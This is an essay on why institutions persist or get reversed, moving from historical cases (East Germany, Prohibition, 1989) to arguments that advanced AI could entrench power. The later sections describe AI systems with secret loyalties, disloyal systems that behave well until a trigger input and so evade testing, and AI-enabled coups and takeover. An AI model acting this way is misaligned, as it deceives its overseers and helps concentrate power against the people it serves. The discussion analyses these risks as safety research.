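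The gap had narrowed by the second survey. About a third of the change came from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood, and the rest from people changing their minds. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would disappear in 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations. Their estimate is probably the closest thing to a historical measurement of how long an institution's effect on minds takes to fade. But they extrapolated from two surveys five years apart, and opinions may not keep converging at the same speed.

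The original study assumed that East and West Germans held similar views before 1945. But Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), as Voth recounts, found that the area that became East Germany already had lower church attendance, more women in paid work and more Communist voters than the rest of the country. Roughly three million people also left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked the regime had more reason to go. Some of the gap in the surveys may therefore predate the regime or reflect who stayed. If so, the regime changed people less than it seemed to, and the gap may shrink to its earlier size rather than disappear.

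Different attitudes also fade at different speeds. Guido Heineck and Bernd Süssmuth (2013) found that within two decades of reunification, East and West Germans took risks to about the same degree, but East Germans were still less trusting. All of this happened after the Communist state had gone and West German laws, schools and newspapers had replaced its own. The figure of one or two generations is therefore for how quickly opinion recovers once an institution has ended. It can't be used to estimate how opinion would have developed if the institution had continued.

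An attitude that seems to have faded can also come back. Voth describes research by Ochsner and Roesel on Austrian towns that Ottoman armies sacked in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. For most of the twentieth century these towns were no more right-wing than others, and a researcher who had looked in 1990 would have concluded that the sieges no longer mattered. But in 2005 the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union, and its support grew most in the towns that the Ottomans had attacked.

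### Constitutions, roads and alcohol

Persistence studies concern the effects that institutions leave behind, but the institutions themselves often don't last long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton gathered data on national constitutions since 1789. Half were gone within about 19 years, and only about a fifth could be expected to last 50. If constitutions kept failing at the rate of half every 19 years, about one in 40 would last a century, and the chance of one lasting a thousand years would be less than one in a quadrillion. An old constitution has better odds than that, because the fragile ones fail early, but the data don't suggest that any constitution is permanent.

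Constitutions also tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, so a constitution may survive because people keep changing what it says. The American constitution of 1789 protected slavery, for example, but an amendment now forbids it. In other countries, a new government may replace the constitution but copy most of the old one. How long a constitution lasts is therefore only a rough guide to how long its rules last. And when a coup ends a constitution, the people behind it aren't necessarily correcting a mistake.

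Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right is a better example of deliberate correction. Driving on the left was a coordination trap of the sort described earlier, since no driver could change sides alone. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent voted to stay on the left, but parliament decided on the switch in 1963. Sweden's land neighbours drove on the right, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. Early on 3 September 1967, traffic stopped, crossed to the other side of the road and set off again at 5 a.m.

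Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right took four years of preparation, and bus companies had to replace or rebuild buses whose doors were now on the wrong side. But the conditions for it were unusually good. One authority could set the date, the police could enforce it, and drivers could learn the new rule in a morning. The switch also didn't require Swedes to change their minds about anything they cared much about. They preferred the left out of habit, but apparently not deeply, and there was no serious campaign to go back.

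National Prohibition was harder to reverse because its supporters had written it into the Constitution. The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drink throughout the United States. Repeal required the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The amendment was repealed in December 1933, although in 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, one of its authors, had said that it had as much chance of repeal as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

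Prohibition could be reversed despite the high formal barrier, which Sheppard seems to have assumed was decisive, because the other conditions for reversal were still in place. Americans could see the smuggling and gang violence, many of them still wanted to drink, and they were free to campaign against the law and vote for politicians who opposed it. The Depression then increased the need for the lost tax revenue. Congress expected many state legislatures to resist repeal, so it sent the amendment to specially elected state conventions, and enough states ratified it within ten months.

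Some effects of Prohibition lasted beyond its repeal. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991) estimated that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then recovered to between 60 and 70 per cent while the ban was still in force. Repeal took less than a year, but drinking hardly changed immediately afterwards and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

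### The hidden opposition of 1989

The Communist governments of Eastern Europe banned the kind of open campaigning that had ended Prohibition, and for decades they looked secure. Most of them lost power within a few months in 1989. A survey taken shortly afterwards asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution. 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

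The economist Timur Kuran attributed the surprise of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe to preference falsification, which means expressing a view in public that one doesn't hold in private. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argued that many East Europeans disliked their governments but hid it, because they could lose a job or a place at university for dissenting. They could see only how others behaved in public, so a person surrounded by people pretending to be loyal would reasonably conclude that resistance was hopeless and go on pretending too.

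Kuran illustrates this with an imaginary society of ten people. Each has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they join. One person will protest alone and one will never protest. The other eight have thresholds of 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The lone protester is 10 per cent of the population, too little to bring in anyone else, so an observer counting protesters would see nothing unusual and the government appears safe. But if one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has an unpleasant encounter with the police and becomes willing to join at 10, the protest grows to 20 per cent. That is enough to bring in the next person, and each new protester brings in another until nine of the ten are protesting.

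In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened one month later. The Soviet Union had used tanks to crush revolts in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made it fairly clear that it would not do so again. In terms of the four conditions, people had wanted a reversal for years, and Gorbachev's policy removed the force that would have prevented one.

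It is difficult to establish how widespread that desire had been. After the governments fell, people who had supported them had good reason to claim that they had always been opposed, as Kuran acknowledged. The explanation also works better after a revolution than before one, because thresholds are private and nobody can use them to predict when a revolution will come. From outside, a country with hidden opposition looks much the same as a country with none.

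Kuran's account implies that the reversal depended on objections that people had kept private. The governments controlled what citizens said far better than what they thought. In the imaginary society, the outcome would have been different if the government had also made some of the protesters content. Suppose the people with thresholds of 20 and 30 come to like the government and will never protest. The unpleasant encounter with the police still brings in one more person, but the protest stops at 20 per cent because the next threshold is 40. The government survives because two people out of ten changed their minds. Of the other eight, one was already content never to protest, and seven are either protesting or would join a big enough crowd.

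Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that silence can eventually change private opinion as well as public opinion. When nobody voices an objection, children grow up without hearing it, and after a few generations hardly anyone may hold the idea that people were once afraid to express. The East European governments lasted about 40 years, so many people in 1989 could remember living under something else. East Germany suggests that a government can change some opinions without making dissenting ideas disappear. If Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln are even partly right, four decades of Communist rule made East Germans more inclined to rely on the state, yet those same people still brought the government down.

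### Which cases researchers choose

Historians and economists who study persistence usually start with a present-day difference that seems to have old roots, so the institutions they study are not a random sample. They have much less reason to publish a paper on a sixteenth-century tax that left no trace, though there must have been thousands of those. Their studies can show that effects sometimes last for centuries, but not how often. Voth's figures on national income give a rough idea of what a wider sample looks like. A country's income per head in 1500 accounts for only about 20 per cent of the variation in 1998.

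Famous reversals are also a selected group, because people remember cases like Prohibition and the Berlin Wall for their dramatic endings. The data on constitutions are less prone to this selection bias because they include constitutions that failed as well as those that survived. Some arrangements may be so entrenched that nobody thinks of them as having had an alternative, and those would be missing from every list.

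The past is also an uncertain guide because of how old institutions usually ended. Abad and Maurer describe the mita decaying over two centuries as workers migrated, bought their way out or refused to report, until abolition was close to a formality. In East Germany, the older generation died and a foreign protector withdrew its support. Voth recounts that when the Roman Empire ended, towns in France survived on their Roman sites, even when these had become inconvenient, while those in Britain collapsed. The towns that later replaced the British ones were much more likely to have good access to rivers and the coast, but Britain got these better sites only because of a disaster that nobody would have chosen. None of the governments in these cases had technology that could stop its officials from dying, its workers from leaving or its subjects from privately disagreeing, so we cannot tell from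 them how long an institution would last with such technology.

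## Arguments that advanced AI could make institutions permanent

The governments that fell in 1989 depended on officials who aged, changed their minds and could refuse orders. In the Forethought report *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could free an institution from depending on such people. They think an institution with AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Its founders would have to store a detailed statement of their values, run AI systems that act on it, keep those systems' aims from changing as they learn, and hold enough power that nobody could interfere.

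They argue that this is feasible but say little about whether anyone would do it. They assume AI about as capable as a person and allow for years of further work after AGI first appears. They are more confident about some steps and time spans than others.

| Claim | How confident they are |
|---|---|
| An institution could store its values without loss | Solid |
| A dominant institution could withstand disasters and opponents | Solid |
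| AI systems could carry out the values without drifting | Somewhat less certain |
| Such a society could last millions of years on Earth | Especially confident |
| Such a society could last trillions of years | More likely than not, unless it meets aliens |

They are most confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. If it gave up economic growth and new technology, it would rarely face a situation that its founders had not foreseen. To last for trillions of years, a society would have to leave Earth before the sun destroyed it, which would require technology that nobody has yet.

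### Storing values and acting on them

Laws and scriptures don't record what their authors would have thought about cases they never imagined. For example, nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology. An AI system could question an institution's founders about thousands of borderline cases and keep everything it learnt. If human brains can one day be emulated on a computer, the founders could store copies of themselves. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

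The stored mind is useful only if the AI systems that run the army, the courts and the power stations do what it wants. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a dominant institution would face an easier version. It could ban rival systems, so its own would not have to be the most capable, and its engineers could spend years studying a single design. The match in values could also be imperfect, because founders might prefer a permanent AI system that mostly agrees with them to a long line of human successors.

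This reply depends on the order of events. A dominant institution has time for slow, careful methods, but it may have become dominant by using AI that its engineers built in a hurry. It would then have to trust those systems, or use them to check their replacements. The three authors accept that companies may deploy AGI widely before anyone solves the alignment problem, and they expect that misaligned AI systems would then end up ruling the world. A failure at this step would therefore not bring back ordinary politics, in which people can reverse changes.

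Testing could also fail to expose a disloyal system. Engineers could put it through thousands of simulated crises, but they cannot produce every input it might meet. For example, nobody can work out the factors of certain very large numbers, though anyone who has the factors can easily check them. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw those factors. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest supervising any system that receives such an input, and inspecting the internal computations of all systems for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to fund the work could build AI transparent enough to inspect, though that is far from a guarantee over a million years.

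### Learning without drifting

An institution can store its values perfectly and still drift from them, because the systems that apply them have to learn about the world. People seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experience can change what they want, and the same may be true of AI.

Suppose an institution's founders ruled that nobody may be punished without a hearing. Three hundred years later, the police want to know whether shutting down a program that behaves like a person counts as punishment. The AI systems that have worked in the courts for decades know the most about such programs, but their views may have moved furthest from the founders'. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it what it needs to know and ask for a ruling. A slanted summary could bias the ruling, so the institution could start several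 copies, give each one the facts in a different order and have them debate the question. It would regularly reset the systems in daily use to an earlier, tested state, and have less experienced copies supervise those that needed long experience.

The economist Robin Hanson, who regards changing values as normal in history, doubts that minds can be preserved so well. In *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of emulated brains, he observed that large software systems become harder to adapt as they age, and argued that minds would also lose flexibility with experience. Resetting a system to an earlier copy avoids this ageing, but the copy's knowledge becomes more outdated as the centuries pass. The more it has to learn before it can give a ruling, the more its values may shift as it learns. A vote among several copies helps if their values drift in different directions, but not if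 they all change their values in response to the same argument.

It is also unclear whether a change of that kind would be drift or progress. If there are moral truths to discover, any institution that reflected for long enough might arrive at much the same values, whatever it started with. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that if institutions did converge in this way, their claim would apply only to those that refuse some philosophical inquiry, not to those that keep thinking about ethics.

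An institution could refuse, though, by using simple AI systems to recognise and block unsettling arguments, or by halting technological change so that few new questions arose. Even an incoherent set of values could survive if nobody was free to examine it. Such an institution would last by preventing one of the four conditions for reversal, that someone notices a mistake.

Finnveden and his co-authors think an institution could probably eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

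### What copies can protect

Their case for lossless storage is stronger. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of its founding data, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year, and once a year replaces any copies that disagree with the majority. The data are lost only if most of the copies are corrupted in the same year.

| Number of copies | Average time until a majority fails | Chance of lasting a million years |
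|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | practically none |
| 3 | 3,400 years | practically none |
| 5 | 100,000 years | 0.005% |
| 7 | 2.9 million years | 71% |
| 11 | 2.3 billion years | 99.96% |

A majority fails about once in 100,000 years with five copies, and about four times in ten billion years with eleven. Each extra pair of copies requires the same resources as the last but makes failure many times less likely, so an institution could reach almost any level of reliability by adding copies.

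Someone has to keep comparing the copies and repairing them. If the comparisons stopped for ten years, the chance of losing a majority of five copies in that time would be about 0.75 per cent, roughly 75 times the chance with yearly checks.

The figures also depend on the copies failing independently. An earthquake that destroys one data centre doesn't threaten the data if the other copies are far away, but distance doesn't protect against a flaw that every copy shares, or a hacker who gets into the software that compares them. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of something corrupting every copy at once, the data will last about 10,000 years on average, and the chance of it lasting a million years is practically zero. Adding more copies to the eleven wouldn't change that.

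Natural disasters are one such risk. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At that rate, the chance of at least one such catastrophe over a million years would be 63 per cent. They expect a civilisation of AI systems to be much hardier than a human one, because it couldn't catch a disease and could use nuclear power or stored energy if dust from an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption blocked out the sun.

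Error correction can't help with mistakes of interpretation. Eleven identical copies of a badly worded rule will agree with one another perfectly.

### What brought earlier regimes down

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI could remove each cause of instability in past states: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technology, and rebellion. They are responding to the fact that past states have all fallen or changed, which seems to count against permanence.

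Foreign powers can end a regime by force, as the Spanish and their local allies did to the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. They can also change it without fighting. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that Soviet party members lost faith in Communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), he wrote that totalitarian regimes survive only if their next leaders are believers, but that future leaders who never meet outside ideas will let the country fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and Caplan considers a move towards one the greatest political danger.

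He considers anything that solves the problem of succession the greatest technological danger. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. The philosopher and computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg thinks a ruler's death usually matters less than these two did, and he explained why in the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018).

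Sandberg used databases of political leaders to estimate how much a ruler's age adds to the risk of losing power, then modelled a world in which rulers did not age. In the model, dictators stayed in power only four years longer on average than the usual 12 or so. A dictator's risk of losing power is high at first, falls as he gets rid of his competitors, and slowly rises again later, partly because of age. Few dictators die of natural causes, because most are brought down by the dangerous people around them, who may get tired of waiting for power.

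Caplan, by contrast, put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018 at 80 per cent. If Stalin had faced a constant risk of losing power that gave him an average of 16 more years, his chance of lasting the 65 years from 1953 would have been under 2 per cent. But by 1953 Stalin had killed most of the people who might have replaced him, so he was not an average dictator. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Against immortality* made a similar point about Sandberg's result, arguing that the few dictators who hold on for a very long time are the ones who matter, since an average gain of four years could mean that a hundred dictators each get four more, or that one gets 400 and the rest get nothing.

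Later work on dictators is inconclusive. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine may be keeping dictators alive, or they may have become better at avoiding removal. Only the first explanation would support Caplan's emphasis on death.

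A ruler's death also does not reliably correct mistakes. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) accepts that the successions after Stalin and Mao produced more reform-minded leaders. He argues in his book on those successions, however, that personal prestige, manoeuvring and coercion decided who won, rather than a debate over policy. If so, the deaths made change possible, but the power struggles could have produced a different kind of leader.

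New technology has changed societies by favouring some values over others, as farming favoured hierarchy, or by helping new ideas spread, as printing helped Protestantism. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that these changes would stop once people had invented everything important, and perhaps sooner, since no invention is likely to let a powerless group defeat one that already controls unlimited numbers of loyal AI systems.

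They divide rebellions into those that a government's own forces start or allow, and those that succeed even though the forces stay loyal. Loyal AI would prevent the first kind, and overwhelming superiority would prevent the second. The risk Sandberg found most important comes from a dictator's human subordinates, so a ruler who stopped ageing but kept those subordinates would gain little, while one who replaced them with loyal machines might gain a great deal.

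The list isn't meant to be complete, and removing the known causes of change doesn't show there are no others. A cause that occurs once in 50,000 years is unlikely to appear in recorded history but would probably occur about 20 times in a million years.

### AI-enabled coups

Replacing subordinates with AI could help a person seize power as well as keep it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that anyone trying to overthrow a government has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can refuse to work, and a plotter who asks too many people for help may be reported. AI systems that can do these people's jobs would remove that check.

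"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. First, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly designed to obey him rather than the law. Second, someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to that person while appearing to serve their users. If those systems then help to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on, and it might spread to the AI systems used by the armed forces of an unsuspecting government. Third, if AI begins to do AI research, one company could pull far ahead of the others, and a few people inside it could use their sole access to its most capable systems to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into military networks.

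Among other safeguards, they recommend that governments require the AI they use to obey the law rather than an individual, that outside auditors search systems for hidden loyalties, and that companies share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. However, one reader on the forum LessWrong suggested, without endorsing the idea, that leaders who feared an AI-enabled coup might put their own allies in charge of supervising AI companies, which would make the safeguard a means of concentrating power.

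*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that exclusive access is less likely to last. It argues that competitors will soon match the strong hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, as they have matched earlier abilities, and that openly available models will eventually follow. It concludes that a small group could then disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment without having the best AI. But a new ruler's enemies could use the same tools, which would make coups more frequent and each regime less secure. That is a serious danger, but it is close to the opposite of permanence. Secret loyalties pose a greater risk of permanence, since a plotter who already controls the army's AI systems could use them to stop the next plotter.

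### Holding power against rivals

To keep power for millions of years, an institution would have to prevent anyone else from building a comparable force. Finnveden and his co-authors consider an extreme method, in which each person is watched all the time by their own loyal AI system. They estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to that of a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's economic output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the total would fall to $7 trillion a year. At the rates of improvement they cite, such a price drop would take between 8 and 26 years, though they warn that current hardware is approaching physical limits.

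They doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. If loyal AI did all the essential work, the government could even ignore what people said about it. Strikes and boycotts wouldn't hurt it, and a crowd like the one that brought down East Germany would have no effect. Voting could change things only if the founders had decided that it should.

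The obvious difficulty is that no government dominates the world today. Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that competition between groups settling space would favour whichever spread fastest, whatever their initial values. On this view, competition would keep changing civilisation, and an institution that spent its resources on preserving its founders' values would lose ground to those that didn't. The outcome might be predictable, but it wouldn't be path dependent, because competition would produce the same winners from many different starting points.

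MacAskill thinks institutions could become permanent even without a single world power. A country could have AI enforce its constitution at home, and the constitution might last indefinitely if the country later became dominant or was strong enough to resist other countries. Two rivals could also agree on a treaty and have AI enforce it, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would uphold the treaty. He still expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, because if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a decisive one.

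MacAskill also describes a world in which rivals survive but can't conquer each other because of defence-dominance, which means that holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until somebody invented a way past them. He suggests the advantage could last indefinitely if defenders still had it at technological maturity, the point at which people have discovered essentially everything there is to discover, because no new weapon would come along to end it.

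Settling space could have the same effect on a much larger scale. If defenders can hold a star system against any attacker, whoever arrives first can keep it for as long as they like. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Governments might let settlers keep whatever they reached first, or auction the stars to the highest bidder, and either rule would turn a temporary advantage in power or wealth into a permanent one. Governments might make this choice in a hurry, without much thought about the distant future.

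MacAskill suggests that star systems might be easy to defend, but nobody knows whether they would be. The replies to Hanson also fit badly with the most confident claim that Finnveden and his co-authors make, which is about a civilisation willing to stagnate. A stagnant state with rivals faces Caplan's dilemma because it falls behind, so only a state without serious rivals can safely stagnate. An institution facing real competition has to keep learning and improving, and the argument about drift is weakest for institutions that do. The case that an institution could last millions of years is therefore much stronger for a world government, or for powers that no longer gain anything by competing, than for one country among several.

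### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be confident of staying in power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government could also entrench more over time, starting with who holds office and later adding particular laws.

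Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and compare three ways the risk might then change.

| Risk in each successive period | Chance of surviving 10 periods | Chance of surviving 1,000 | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Falls more slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 74% | 47% | 0 |
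| Stays at 10% | 35% | practically none | 0 |

If the risk halves each period, nearly all the danger comes in the first few periods, and a regime that survives them will probably never fall. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the regime is certain to fall eventually. In the middle row, the risk shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the regime still falls in the end. A regime can last for ever only if the risks in all future periods add up to a finite total.

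MacAskill's periods also double in length, which matters if the question is whether a regime could last a very long time rather than forever. Suppose the leaders' chance of surviving each period stays at 90 per cent. The regime will fall eventually, but it would have a 17 per cent chance of surviving the first 17 periods, which total 1.3 million years if the first lasts 10 years. Persistent path-dependence may therefore need much less than perfect security.

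No historical evidence shows a government's risk falling at close to these rates. The risk to Sandberg's dictators falls at first but later rises, and half of all national constitutions last no more than about 19 years. MacAskill speculates that America's founders may have achieved something of the kind. Liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years, and they would last far longer if the United States led the development of AI and built those values into institutions that AI enforced. But his example is one of the most successful constitutions ever written, and it has survived partly because it was amended. The example shows that early choices can still matter when a powerful new technology arrives, but it is weak evidence about whether a regime that tries to entrench itself today would succeed.

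### From feasible to likely

MacAskill expects some people to try to make their institutions permanent. Rulers throughout history have suppressed rival beliefs, and anyone who cares about an outcome has a reason to keep enough power to protect it. He argues that very rapid technological change would strengthen this motive. Leaders might introduce mass surveillance for the defensible purpose of stopping someone from making a biological weapon, then find that it also protected them from opponents. If medicine also let them live indefinitely, self-interest alone would make them plan for the distant future.

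The published estimates measure different things. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide for people choosing careers, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The two figures are compatible because much about the future could become permanent without a totalitarian state. Settling space under bad property rules would be enough, and so might a generation of parents or engineers designing their successors to share their opinions. Both estimates are personal judgements, not based on any record of similar events.

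Finnveden and his co-authors also offer a general reason to expect some lock-in eventually. If society has even a small, steady chance each year of entering a state that it can't leave, it will enter one sooner or later. With a chance of one in a thousand a year, the probability is 63 per cent after a thousand years and 99 per cent after five thousand. This is the reverse of the Ergodic Theorem, under which history stops mattering because there is always some way back. To avoid lock-in, people would have to keep reducing the yearly chance, just as a regime's risk of ending must keep shrinking if the regime is to last for ever. But the three authors point out that a society that had made every such state permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something about itself.

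## Case studies of institutions that come to depend on AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose the means of reversing a change even if there is no group seizing power with AI for them to resist. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work one task at a time, and each replacement makes sense to whoever pays for it, people could lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it.

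### Being needed as a form of influence

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions by being needed, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more. Soldiers who can refuse orders limit a government whether or not it holds elections. A firm that sells to households has to make things they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour.

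Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. If a strike cuts that $80 billion by a tenth, the government loses $8 billion. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and people contribute only $5 billion, a strike that cuts people's share by a tenth loses the government only $500 million. The strikers have the same legal rights and are just as angry, but the government has much less reason to negotiate.

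Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a rentier state, which can ignore its citizens because it lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing them. The evidence on rentier states is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no sign that relying on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears after the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil industries. Even the richest oil state needs human police, so none of these countries shows what would happen in a state that could do without them.

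Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another only moves the problem. If people elected a government that taxed AI companies and shared out the money, those who used to fund the state would depend on it for their income, which would give the state power over them. AI companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying and influencing public opinion, and the resulting friendlier rules would raise their profits again. If people asked the state to protect culture from AI-made propaganda, officials would gain more control over what citizens read just as they came to need those citizens less.

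On this account, all four conditions for reversal weaken together. People may not notice the change, because the economy would be growing and wages might rise for years before collapsing. They may not want to go back if AI companions and advisers have influenced what they value. Employers and students may stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, so people could start losing the ability to go back before the machines can do the work. Automated police could then stop anyone who still objected.

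Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls an institution's loss of ability a "capacity cascade". Each crisis pulls the institution's experts away from long-term work. Some of them leave, and rebuilding their teams would require competing for funding with automated systems that look cheaper. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, because they come from a simulation and not from observing real institutions.

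### Slow adoption and organised resistance

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Similarly, a new AI method changes little until somebody builds a product with it and organisations learn to use the product. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

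In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. They had compiled a list of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating the risk of crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. One tool for predicting sepsis appeared accurate in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because its developers had let it take into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat it.

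Narayanan and Kapoor think people can and should stay in control, and that more and more of their work will consist of specifying, monitoring and auditing what AI does. They expect market forces to drive most of this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They also want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit harm. Examples include protecting the free press and whistleblowers and preventing a few companies from controlling the technology. They accept that AI could concentrate power and help authoritarian governments, but think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

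In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out politics. He says the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, and that they treat the public as onlookers. People have organised against disruptive technology before, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects people who depend on AI for their living to defend it and people who lose out to oppose it, with different results in China, Europe and the United States. Fear of advanced AI might even cause an upheaval that redirects its development before it arrives.

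Both objections weaken the claim that disempowerment is the likely outcome, but they have less bearing on whether it could be reversed. Slow adoption gives people more time to react, but a court that takes 30 years to lose its last experienced clerk ends up as dependent as one that takes three, and the change may be harder to notice. It is also uncertain that adoption will be slow. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that claim and the idea that there are strict speed limits on progress. Evidence about the systems that agencies buy may also miss much of their staff's use of AI, since a caseworker can paste a file into a chatbot without anyone approving a purchase.

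Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor say supports the worry about dependence. They think a person who has to approve every AI decision will usually become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less careful competitor. They also explain that market discipline worked for self-driving cars but not for social media because people can easily trace a crash to a car company, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media feeds have done. Harms from a slow loss of institutional skill are more like those from social media. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) calls the American government's record on building resilience "underwhelming". Their original essay also excludes military AI, though armies are central to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

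Resistance has a similar limitation. The screenwriters won restrictions on AI in 2023 because studios still needed them, but the gradual argument is about what happens when employers no longer need workers. Jedlička himself notes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived and that a government that suppresses a revolt may end up stronger. He also concedes that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

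### Systems that governments cancelled

Governments often abandon automated systems. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) studied cancelled projects to learn from them. The study covered 61 projects across Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022). Whittaker and Taylor, of the law firm Burges Salmon, note that some had missed their goals and others had done serious harm.

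An agency has its own reasons to get rid of software that doesn't work, but it may want to keep software that saves money by harming other people. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations give up harmful systems, defines abandonment as a decision made from above, usually after calls from below. The people a system harms often can't opt out, so they have to persuade someone else to act. Abandonment differs from repair, in which the organisation improves the system and goes on depending on it.

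How long this takes varies greatly. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school exams, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set A-level grades. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government dropped it after four days of protest. All four conditions held. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, ministers soon wanted to end the row, no law stood in the way, and the teachers' grades were already on file to replace the algorithm's. But some universities had already given students' places to other people.

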